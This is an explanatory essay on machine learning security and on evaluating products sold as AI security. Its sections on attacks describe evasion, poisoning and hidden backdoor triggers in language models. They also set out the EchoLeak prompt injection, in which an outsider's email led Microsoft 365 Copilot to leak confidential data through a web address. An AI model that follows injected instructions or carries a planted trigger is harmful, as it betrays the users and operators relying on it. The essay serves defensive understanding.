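# Machine learning security and how to judge products that claim to control its risks

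## What machine learning security covers and how the field began

Machine learning security (MLsec) is the discipline of protecting systems that contain learned models against deliberate attack. A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Spam filters, face recognition, fraud detection and chatbots all contain one. Researchers have published attacks on such systems since 2004, but dedicated institutes, standards groups and a market for protective products came much later.

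### Models, language models and agents

Under Tom Mitchell's well-known 1997 definition of machine learning, a program learns from experience E, with respect to tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. For a spam filter, T is sorting mail, E is a set of messages that people have marked as spam or not, and P is the share of messages the filter sorts correctly. Training is the procedure that turns these marked messages into a working filter. The software starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It runs examples through them, compares the results with the right answers, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The final numbers and the code that computes with them make up the model.

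A language model estimates which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024) describes three stages of making one. First, the developer trains the model on an enormous quantity of text from the internet, which nobody has to label because the next token in the text is itself the right answer. Next comes fine-tuning, in which people supply the outputs they would like for chosen inputs. Last, the developer places standing instructions before whatever the user types. These instructions are part of the prompt and change the model's output without changing its parameters.

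An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as write. For example, a shop's agent might read customers' email, look up their orders and issue refunds. If it goes wrong, it can lose the shop money, not just produce bad text as a chatbot would.

### Why the data become part of what needs protecting

Gary McGraw, a software security specialist who now runs a research institute for machine learning security, explains what is new about machine learning by distinguishing HOW from WHAT. A programmer who knows how to do a task, he told the podcast Decipher, can "type in the how, one instruction at a time". Someone who does not know how cannot write that program, but may have a big pile of WHAT, meaning examples of inputs paired with the correct outputs. Training produces a machine that reproduces the WHAT, but even the people who built it still do not know the HOW.

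The shop could have a programmer write three rules for its refund system. The order number must exist, the parcel must have come back within thirty days, and the refund may not exceed the price. A reviewer can read these rules and look for gaps. The shop could instead train a model on fifty thousand old emails, each with the decision a clerk made. The reviewer would then have no rules to read, and the system's behaviour would reflect the clerks' decisions, including their mistakes and favours.

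So anyone who can change the training examples can change the program without editing its code. Changing training data to make the trained model misbehave is called poisoning. A model can also leak confidential data it was trained on. McGraw's example, in The Parallax's *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)*, is a model that a bank trains on customers' financial records to decide on loans. The records leave traces in the finished model, and an attacker who works backwards from it may recover some of the confidential data. Publishing a model may therefore expose its training data even if the company has secured the original database. McGraw (2021), in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, calls data the most important aspect of the subject and ranks the learning algorithm, the technical core of machine learning, as the smaller risk.

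Language models are trained on more data than anyone could read. McGraw told Decipher that developers use fourteen trillion examples, scraped so hastily that they include errors and deliberately poisoned data. In his conversation with Farrow, he put the figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 1.4 trillion. The two figures differ tenfold, and both are only estimates because OpenAI had stopped publishing such details, but his point holds for either.

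The contrast is clearer for a spam filter than for the refund assistant, because a modern assistant combines a learned model, standing instructions in English (a sort of HOW, though the model may not follow them) and a good deal of ordinary code that fetches orders and moves money. Phil Venables, formerly head of information security at Goldman Sachs and then at Google Cloud, told McGraw on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in 2026 that controlling AI is in large part a matter of managing old-fashioned software risk, and he put data governance second. Securing only the model would leave out most of the shop's system, but the model still has to be secured along with the rest.

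### Three subjects with one name

"AI security" can mean protecting learned systems, which is MLsec, or using them to protect other things, such as a network or an inbox. People often confuse both with AI safety, which deals largely with harm that no attacker caused.

The first two are confused most often. In April 2026, headlines focused on AI as a tool of attack or defence, because Anthropic's model Mythos had alarmed the security world with its skill at finding unknown flaws in ordinary software. Goldman (2026), in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*, reports from a meeting overshadowed by those headlines, where specialists were trying to settle how to protect AI systems themselves. A model that finds flaws in software can find them in AI applications too, but this skill is no evidence that the model itself is hard to attack. A buyer should therefore ask which of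 the two a product advertised as "AI security" provides. Some products belong to both categories. A filter, often sold as a guardrail or AI firewall, blocks model inputs or outputs that it classifies as hostile, and many filters are themselves learned models that can be attacked. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, observed that the learned component of a spam or malware detector can turn out to be the weakest link.

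In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose distinguishing security from safety by intent. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, so that its confidentiality, integrity and availability are preserved.

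Their example is a message $m$ that Alice sends to Bob. She attaches a checksum, $S = \mathrm{CRC}(m)$, a short number that anyone can compute from the message. Bob recomputes it from the message he receives. If noise on the line has garbled the text, the two numbers will almost certainly differ, and Bob will know. But Eve, an attacker who wants Bob to read something false, can change the message, compute a new checksum for her version and send both, and Bob's check will pass. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, $S = \mathrm{MAC}(m, k)$, which depends on a secret key $k$ that only she and Bob hold. The checksum works well against accidents, and no amount of testing on accidental noise would have shown that it fails against Eve.

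Not everyone separates safety from security by intent. As Lin and colleagues note, the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety, and some researchers put resistance to attack there too. Intent is also hard for a company to determine. If the refund assistant pays the wrong person, the loss is the same whether it misread an honest email or a thief wrote the email to mislead it, and the shop may not be able to tell which from the log. The remedies differ, though. A filter for hostile messages won't stop the assistant from misreading an honest email. For that, the shop needs better testing or a clerk who checks large refunds.

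### From spam filters to language models

Spam filters were among the first uses of machine learning in computer security and, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), the first such systems to be attacked. Biggio and Roli date the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a simple learned filter while leaving it readable to a human. Changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it is called evasion. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning suits hostile settings at all, and divided attacks into those on training and those on the finished system.

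In 2005, without waiting for published research, spammers began putting their text inside images, where text filters could not detect it. Defenders responded with signatures of known images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and defenders turned to filters trained on visual features. Image spam declined, and spammers moved on to other methods.

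Many papers nonetheless date the field from 2014, and Biggio and Roli wrote partly to correct them. That year, Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to the fact that changes too small for a person to notice could make a deep network (a model with many layers of parameters) mislabel a photograph. The result startled people because these networks had seemed so good at the task. By late 2017, Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers on the subject from the previous two years, some of which rediscovered what the spam researchers already knew.

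McGraw and three associates founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a non-profit, in January 2019, when he retired from the software company Synopsys. He had programmed neural networks as a student around 1989 and wanted to know what had changed since. He told IEEE, the engineers' association, in an interview that the machines had become much faster and the data sets much bigger. The group read research papers together and was unimpressed by how little the builders of deep networks seemed to know about security.

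In BIML's first article, *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, McGraw, Bonett and colleagues (2019) wrote that earlier work had mostly studied particular attacks on running systems or the operation of existing systems. They wanted to examine the design before anyone builds the system, using an architectural risk analysis, which reviews each component to list what could go wrong and how badly. Biggio and Roli had already urged designers to anticipate attackers before deployment by simulating attacks and preparing countermeasures, but they studied the classifier. BIML studied the whole production process, including where the data came from and who cleaned them, which matters to a company that buys its model from someone else.

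After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, businesses began to build on language models that a handful of developers had trained. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) had published an analysis of machine learning in general in January 2020, and it followed with one of language models in January 2024, according to its list *BIML Results*. McGraw was struck by the change in who makes the decisions. BIML divides a machine learning system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and a customer who buys a language model cannot see four of them. The supplier has chosen the training data, divided it up and decided when training was finished, and the customer takes on the risks of those choices.

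The possible damage also grew. Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities* contrasts a spam filter, which misfiles an email when attacked, with a generative model, which can produce misleading, harmful or confidential material. A generative model with access to tools can also take actions, such as paying refunds.

The first products were filters, followed by software that generates attacks to look for failures and by scanners that inspect model files for tampering. By March 2026 the category was distinct enough for a testing firm, SecureIQLab, to write a test plan for it. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) contrasts tools that analyse prompts and tool calls by probability with older ones that match web requests against fixed rules. Larger firms have been buying the start-ups. McGraw's *Biography* lists CalypsoAI, an AI security company now owned by the network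 firm F5, among those he has advised, so he has had a commercial connection with the market he often criticises.

### How far it is a discipline

Machine learning security is clearly an established research subject. Papers on it go back more than twenty years, and a specialist workshop reached its tenth edition in 2017. Undergraduates now study it too. Pomona College's *Machine Learning Security* (2026), for example, is lecture 26 of an ordinary computer science course. Practitioners have also begun to meet. Gadi Evron, who runs an AI security start-up, planned a conference in 2026 for 120 people, or 200 at most. He told McGraw in another episode of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that it received almost 500 proposals for talks.

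AI security has many standards, but they are inconsistent. The Washington meeting that Goldman attended brought together people from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on secure software, the Coalition for Secure AI and several other bodies. She found overlapping frameworks, competing recommendations and little agreement on where an organisation should start. Those present had not settled what it means to measure whether an AI system is secure, or whether guidance should address capabilities or outcomes. A company can follow a respected framework fully and find that a customer or auditor expected a different one.

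Job roles are even less settled. McGraw asked Venables whether a single team is responsible for AI security in a large company. Venables answered that in banks several teams share it: security, compliance, legal, and the groups that have long checked mathematical models before the bank uses them. He thought this structure put banks in good shape and was rare elsewhere. In other firms the work tends to fall to the chief information security officer, who may then have to answer the board's questions about bias and privacy as well. This is one experienced man's impression, and a count of job titles would be better evidence, but it fits a field in which vendors may struggle to find the right person to contact.

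McGraw complains that people use "AI security", "adversarial AI" and "machine learning security" interchangeably. He prefers the last because it emphasizes engineering. Evron replied that anyone who says "ML security" will impress veterans of the field but lose most of the people who need help. He also said the terms will converge in time, as he thinks terms usually do.

### The comparison with 1998

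*No Security Meter for AI* (2026), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), says that AI security in 2026 is as immature as software security was in 1998. In 1998, according to BIML, the industry concentrated on one well-known flaw, the buffer overflow, and one way of looking for flaws, penetration testing. A buffer overflow is a programming error that lets a program write more data into a stretch of memory than fits there, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to take control. Penetration testing means having people try to break in from outside. Today most security people talk about prompt injection as the flaw and red teaming as the way to look for it. Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or user's, and red teaming is penetration testing with a model as the target.

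McGraw's objection to that method is an old one. When testers try the attacks they know and find nothing, the owner declares the system secure, although the tests show only that those attacks failed. Software security got further by examining code, then designs, and eventually what companies actually do. McGraw's *BSIMM* describes the best-known study of company practice, the Building Security In Maturity Model, which has no equivalent in MLsec. He and two co-authors first published the model in 2009, eleven years after the date in the comparison. The edition announced in Synopsys' *BSIMM15* (2025) covers 121 organisations.

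In *On AI Security*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called BIML's paper a good report and reprinted its summary without adding an argument of his own. There is some reason for caution about McGraw as a source. He helped create software security and co-wrote BSIMM, so it would be natural for him to see the same history starting again in machine learning. The period of software history he compares it to has also changed. In 2019 he told The Parallax that machine learning reminded him of software in the early 1990s. Taken literally, his two comparisons would mean that the field has covered five to eight years of software's history in seven years, but they are probably too loose to support that calculation.

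Evidence that ordinary practitioners already work on design would count against the comparison, and there is some. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, looks at whole applications and concludes that a model which takes in arbitrary input should have no access to anything an attacker should not reach. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, suggests that other design choices can sometimes remove a risk that nobody knows how to train out of the model. Software people in 1998 had much less to read. McGraw says that when he wondered in those years where a programmer could learn to avoid security mistakes, the answer was nowhere, and his own book came out in 2001. These examples show that design work exists, but BIML's claim is about what most people do. A survey of companies would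 settle it. Venables thinks the field is "on the cusp" of being able to run one for AI, and if a sound study appeared in the next year or two, MLsec would be well ahead of the timetable that the comparison implies.

A more serious doubt is whether machine learning security will improve as software security did after 1998. McGraw is encouraged by that earlier improvement, but programmers can find a buffer overflow and fix it permanently. Apostol Vassilev, who leads research on AI security at NIST, told Goldman that no finite set of guardrails withstands every hostile prompt, so defenders must keep updating their protections and plan to recover from the attacks that get through. If he is right, hostile prompts are a different kind of problem from buffer overflows, and buyers cannot count on this market to mature as the earlier one did.

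## How attacks on learned systems differ from attacks on ordinary software

A buffer overflow is a mistake in particular lines of code, but most attacks on learned systems don't need such a mistake. They exploit things the system is supposed to do, such as learning from its data and responding to whatever text it receives. Some attacks on these systems are still ordinary software attacks, and the usual fixes work against them.

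### How the catalogues divide the ground

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy, sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker must control. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong results or obtain confidential information. For generative models, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which someone gets round the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or only the inputs. With a language model, controlling a document or web page that the model will read later can be enough. The taxonomy also records how much the attacker knows, from white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, to black-box attackers, who know little beyond its answers.

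The most useful question for a buyer is what an attacker can control. Anyone with an email address can send text to the shop's refund assistant, but very few people can change the parameters of the model behind it.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, arranges its catalogue ATLAS by the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage. ATLAS follows the pattern of MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks and includes case studies. OWASP's shorter list for developers names ten weaknesses of applications that use language models, and the 2025 edition puts prompt injection first. It also includes giving a model more power than its task requires, passing its output unchecked to other software, and misinformation, which can occur without an attacker.

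These catalogues overlap only partly. For example, ATLAS includes the theft of a password to the cloud account where a model runs, but Vassilev and colleagues leave that to the catalogues of conventional security. A product that claims to cover one catalogue may therefore leave out much of another.

### Evasion

Evasion is easiest to follow on a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results:

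$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{1000}x_{1000} + b$$

Suppose a filter flags an email when $s$ is above zero. It uses 1,000 features, every weight is either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and a certain hostile email scores 0.5. The attacker shifts each feature by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each shift contributes only 0.001, but all of them push the same way:

$$\Delta s = -\sum_{i=1}^{1000} |w_i| \times 0.1 = -1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = -1.0$$

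The score drops from 0.5 to −0.5, and the email gets through.

Now suppose each feature instead shifts up or down by 0.1 at random. Most of the shifts cancel out. The total typically moves by about $\sqrt{1000} \times 0.001 \approx 0.03$, so the margin of 0.5 is nearly sixteen times the typical disturbance. A tester who used only random noise, even for years, would conclude that the filter was very stable. The attacker's total grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random total grows only with its square root, so the gap is wider still for a photograph with a million pixel values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), arguing that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough over small distances for the same arithmetic to apply.

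The attacker needs to know which way to push each feature. A white-box attacker can calculate this. A black-box attacker who sees the score can change one feature at a time and see how the score moves, which takes about a thousand queries in this example. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand, even against deep networks. Attackers can also build a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and try that attack on the real target. Such attacks often transfer because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries.

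A spammer can't shift the wording of an email by 0.1 in a thousand directions, though, and the attacks seen in practice tend to be cruder. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake login pages) that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, among which researchers found 100 deliberate evasions. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the mathematical methods of the research papers. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures. The linear example shows why a model can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still easy to fool, but it is little help in predicting which trick a criminal will try.

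### Poisoning and hidden triggers

Poisoning takes place earlier, during training. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, corrupted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Two years later, Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter by sending it spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail. After retraining on these messages, the filter began to block legitimate mail. The owner of a filter poisoned this way will probably notice, because it becomes less accurate for everyone.

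A backdoor is much harder to notice because the attacker teaches the model to misbehave only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues showed this in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels. The trained classifier put any image with the patch into the class they had chosen. Ordinary test images had no patch, so the classifier still scored well on the usual accuracy test.

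An attacker may be able to poison a model without falsifying any labels. Suppose the shop retrains its refund model every month on its clerks' decisions. A thief sends fifty small, honest claims that all end with the same odd phrase, and the clerks rightly approve them. The retrained model may treat the phrase as a sign of a valid claim, and the thief can then add it to a dishonest one. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning because all the labels are correct. It generally takes more examples than poisoning with false labels.

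In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that adding about 250 documents to the training text was enough to teach language models of every size they tested to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 did not work reliably. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and each was trained on an amount of text in proportion to its size, so the largest saw more than twenty times as much as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016 per cent of the training text. People had tended to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, in which case the largest model would have needed some 5,000 documents where the smallest needed 250.

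The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning. But gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and to spot, and commercial models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. It is still unknown whether a few hundred documents could plant something subtler in such a model during its main training. Even so, the result means that a model can't be assumed safe just because its training set is very large.

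An attacker would still have to get the documents into the training set. Vassilev and colleagues note that some training sets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its contents. They consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because it requires control over training, and all their examples involve systems that kept learning from the public. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. The shop would expose itself to similar attacks if it retrained on incoming mail.

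Backdoors can also survive further training. Researchers have planted some that survived a customer's fine-tuning and others that survived a developer's safety training. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without extra assumptions about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. In the shop's case, an odd phrase that goes with honest claims might be a thief's trigger or just the way people write in one town.

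### Extraction of data and models

A trained model holds traces of its data, as McGraw's bank example showed, and attackers can extract them in several ways. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data. Training reduces a model's error on its training examples, so an unusually small error on a record suggests that it was among them. If the model comes from a study of patients with a rare disease, a person's membership reveals their diagnosis. Language models can also repeat passages from their training text. Researchers have recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by giving a model one sentence and letting it continue.

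The operator's standing instructions to a language model can leak too. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small fixed set of questions recovered more than 60 per cent of these instructions from certain models in some tests. A shop that includes its refund limits or a password in the instructions should assume that customers will eventually read them.

Attackers can copy a model by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. The copy does not need the same parameters to be useful. It saves the attacker the cost of development, and it gives an attacker with only black-box access to the original a similar model whose internals they can inspect. Researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection by training a copy and using what they learned from it against the original.

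Extraction of training data is unusual in having a defence with a mathematical guarantee, differential privacy. Let $M$ be the training procedure, let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ in one person's record, and let $S$ be any set of possible results. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including someone's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11 per cent, so an attacker who studies the result learns very little about that person. But protection this strong usually reduces accuracy, so practitioners choose larger values. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which under the formula above would allow the probability of a result to rise by a factor of about 330 million. The actual leak is probably far smaller, because the bound covers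 the worst case, but a guarantee this weak cannot show that. To measure the leak, Vassilev and colleagues recommend planting artificial records in the data and testing how well an attacker can detect them. Differential privacy protects only the data, so it does not stop someone from copying the model.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues repeat two explanations of why this works. The first is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is that the model learns far more from its main training than its safety training covers. For example, it may understand a request in a rare language even though nobody trained it to refuse in that language.

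Vassilev and colleagues call prompt injection direct when the attacker is the system's user, and indirect when the attacker plants text in something the model will read for someone else. They count a jailbreak as a direct attack meant to get round restrictions. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Sander Schulhoff, who organised the prompt injection competition HackAPrompt, instead uses "jailbreak" for an attack on a bare model and "prompt injection" for an attack on a model to which a developer has given a task. A vendor's count of "injections blocked" can therefore cover different attacks, depending on the definition used. A stranger's email to the refund assistant may control where the shop's money goes, but the attack is hard to classify as direct or indirect because the customer is a sort of user and the email arrives as material to process.

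One product with this flaw is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and documents. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed an attack on it called EchoLeak. An outsider could email an employee instructions meant for the assistant, and the employee didn't have to click on anything for the attack to work. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the software retrieved the email along with confidential documents. The model followed the email's instructions and put confidential information into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser automatically requested that address, which sent the information outside the company.

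Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customer had been affected, so EchoLeak is known only as a demonstration by researchers. Their email got past Copilot's filter against injected instructions. The attack worked because the model treated an outsider's text as instructions and the surrounding software gave it a way to send data out. Engineers can close a particular way out with ordinary code, but it is harder to stop the model from following an outsider's instructions.

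### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection often reminds experienced web developers of SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose the shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever the customer types into an SQL command. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of an order number can change the command, and perhaps read or delete the whole database.

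Parameterised queries fix this. The programmer sends the database a command with a placeholder for the customer's text, and the database parses the command before filling the placeholder with the text as a value. If the customer types SQL, the database searches for an order number matching that text and finds none. The programmer does not need a list of known attacks, because no text in the placeholder can become a command.

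Vassilev and colleagues call the flaw behind prompt injection similar to the one behind SQL injection, since a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a note for the centre, David C accepts the resemblance but thinks it leads people to expect the same sort of repair. A database carries out commands and stores values as separate operations, and a parameterised query ensures that the customer's text is only ever stored. A language model has a single operation, predicting the next token from all the tokens so far, and it receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one sequence.

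Developers can put tags around the email and train the model to give tagged text less authority. This often helps, but the model processes the tags as tokens, like the rest of its input, and the training makes it less likely to obey the email but can't guarantee that it won't. Filters that look for known phrases are also weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

David C prefers another old idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and concludes that its operator should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. If the refund assistant's payment tool can send any amount to any account, the shop should assume that anyone who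 emails the assistant can do the same.

His argument concerns current models and does not rule out a future language model with separate channels. He says only that there is a good chance the problem will never be properly solved. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and the flaw is now rare after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave of breaches with language models. If he is right that they lack a comparable fix, those breaches may not decline as SQL injection attacks did.

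### Denial of service and tampered files

Some attacks are meant only to make a system slow, expensive or useless. Certain inputs make a neural network do far more computation than usual, and an injected instruction can make a language model carry out a long task before it answers. The mechanism is new, but the operator can respond as they would with any overloaded website, by limiting the time, length and cost of each answer and the number of requests from each sender. These limits don't help against an injected instruction that tells the model it may no longer use one of its tools. A customer service assistant, for example, might still reply promptly but be unable to look up orders.

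Model files can carry malware, just as other downloads can. A downloaded model is a large file of parameters, but some common formats, such as Python's pickle, can also hold code that runs when the file is loaded. An attacker can use this to install malware before anyone uses the model. Formats that store only numbers avoid this problem, and model scanners look for hidden code in files in other formats.

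A model file with no hostile code can still contain a backdoor in its parameters. The customer can check a cryptographic fingerprint to confirm that the file is the one its publisher released, but the fingerprint will also match if the publisher put the backdoor there. Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who built a model that seemed harmless at full precision and became harmful once quantised. Testing only the published version can therefore miss harmful behaviour in the quantised version that the customer runs.

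### Specification, repair and repeatable results

A tester of ordinary software can often compare a program's behaviour with a written specification. For example, a shop's rule that a refund may not exceed the price is complete, and a single violation proves a fault. Nobody can write such a complete rule for recognising a stop sign or an honest complaint, which is usually why the developer used machine learning.

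Researchers get round this by substituting something they can measure. For instance, they may require that the model's answer stay the same when an image changes by less than a certain mathematical distance. One method, randomised smoothing, can guarantee this for some images by classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the most common answer. But people want a model that no change can fool if a person would still see the same thing. Cropping or blurring a picture can alter it by a large mathematical distance, so such a guarantee would have been true but would not have stopped the phishing attackers.

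It is also hard to fix a flaw in a learned system without changing its other behaviour. In the linear filter above, each weight contributed one thousandth of the attack's effect, so correcting one would leave 99.9 per cent of it. Halving all the weights and the constant $b$ would halve the attack's effect to 0.5, but it would also halve the email's original score to 0.25, so the attack would still succeed. The developer has to retrain the filter to rely on different features, which will also change how it classifies other emails. The standard method is adversarial training, which adds examples altered by attacks, with their correct labels, to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues write that this makes a model more resistant but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

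Schulhoff gives the example of Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in assistant. Researchers reported a prompt injection flaw and Perplexity announced a repair, but the flaw was still there. They reported it again, with the same result. He thinks Perplexity could only have removed the problem by removing much of what the browser does. The episode is what we would expect if he were right, but it doesn't prove it alone, because a slow or careless repair of ordinary software can produce a similar sequence.

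Finally, results vary between runs. Software usually chooses each token at random, according to probabilities calculated by the language model, so the same email can get different replies. If a hostile email wins a refund in 1 per cent of runs, independently each time, a tester who tries it ten times has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no successes, while a thief who sends it 500 times has a more than 99 per cent chance of getting at least one refund. Ordinary programs have intermittent faults too, but a tester can often treat one clean run of an ordinary program as evidence about the next.

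The same variation makes attacks harder to investigate. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* covers a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, who warned that an incident is hard to reproduce when outputs differ under similar conditions. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes NIST's conclusion that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. The shop can log the complete input, the output and every tool call to preserve some evidence of what happened, even if it can't reproduce the incident.

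### Do the lessons of software security transfer?

McGraw told The Parallax in 2019 that machine learning algorithms are software, not a black box. He wanted to apply the lessons of two decades of software security to them by examining a system's parts, the data it consumes, what people ask it to do and what happens if it fails. He was less confident about repairs, and said research on attacks had hardly reached the question of how to fix these systems "or if they're even fixable".

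Schulhoff argues that the problem is different in kind: "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". He says a programmer can be almost certain that a patch has removed a bug, whereas the fault almost certainly remains after someone patches a model. He concludes that a company needs an AI researcher more than a conventional security specialist. He has considerable experience, since HackAPrompt collected over 600,000 attacks. He also sells courses and testing in AI security, so he benefits if companies think their existing staff lack the knowledge. However, he tells most companies that prompt injection is not a concern for them, which is unlikely to help his sales.

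The two men are partly answering different questions. McGraw discusses how to examine a system, and Schulhoff discusses whether anyone can repair the model inside it. Schulhoff also writes, in line with McGraw's view, that most of the prompt injection flaws he sees come from lapses in ordinary security practice, such as failing to isolate untrusted code or restrict access to data. How far each man is right depends on the attack.

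| Attack | Nearest ordinary problem | Does the ordinary repair carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Malware disguised to get past a scanner | No permanent repair in either case |
| Poisoning and hidden triggers | A supplier who plants hostile code | Partly: the owner can control who supplies data, but cannot read a model as one reads code |
| Extraction | Theft of a database or a program | Partly: limits on queries slow it down, and differential privacy protects data at some cost in accuracy |
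| Prompt injection | SQL injection | Not inside the model; restrictions on its tools do carry over |
| Jailbreak | A user who gets round a content filter | No permanent repair in either case |
| Denial of service | An overloaded website | Mostly |
| Tampered model file | A hostile download | Yes for hidden code, no for altered parameters |

Schulhoff's view best fits evasion, jailbreaks, prompt injection and hidden triggers, because these attacks exploit what the model has learned. McGraw's fits denial of service, hostile code in files and everything around the model, since the surrounding software still has all its old flaws. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, for a consultation that closed in March 2026, mentions faulty authentication and memory management as risks that agents share with other software. For example, the shop's order lookup might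 let one customer see another's address by changing a digit in the order number. An attacker could exploit this flaw through the assistant or the website, and the same few lines of code would fix it in both.

Schulhoff's distinction between safe and dangerous cases is less convincing. He says hostile prompts are no concern for a chatbot that retrieves documents, provided the company has set the access permissions properly. EchoLeak is a counterexample. The employee was entitled to read every document that Copilot retrieved, but the information still leaked because an outsider could add text to the collection and the answer could send data elsewhere. Schulhoff's advice holds only if outsiders cannot add text or answers cannot send data elsewhere.

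His remark about brains also proves less than he intends. Security specialists have always had to protect organisations whose employees a good liar could fool. Banks can't make their clerks impossible to fool, so they limit what one clerk can pay out and require a second signature above that amount. A company can restrict a model it can't patch in much the same way, which is closer to McGraw's position than to Schulhoff's. But the model is more vulnerable than a clerk in two ways. A clerk who has turned down the same story three times grows suspicious, while an assistant that processes each email separately handles the fourth attempt like the first. A thief who finds an email that works on the assistant can also try it on every other shop that uses the same model, whereas a story that works on one clerk may fail on the next.

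## Working out which risks matter and which products address them

To set sensible limits on a language model, a company has to know what the model can read and do, and it should find this out before talking to vendors. Gray Swan's *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* (2026) advises buyers to distrust vendors who open with a list of frameworks instead of asking what the customer's agent can do, which tools it has and what data it can see. The advice suits Gray Swan's business, since the company sells attack software and defences that it fits to each customer's system. It is still good advice, and a company can answer those questions without a vendor.

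### Four steps for the refund assistant

Suppose the shop's refund assistant reads 10,000 customer emails a day and one in 1,000 is hostile. That makes ten hostile emails and 9,990 harmless ones, including those from customers who are rude, confused or mistaken about the refund policy. For each email, an ordinary program looks up the sender's order. It places the order record and the email after the shop's standing instructions and sends everything to a language model that runs on a supplier's computers. The model's output can be a reply to the customer, a request for another record or a command to pay a refund, and the program carries it out.

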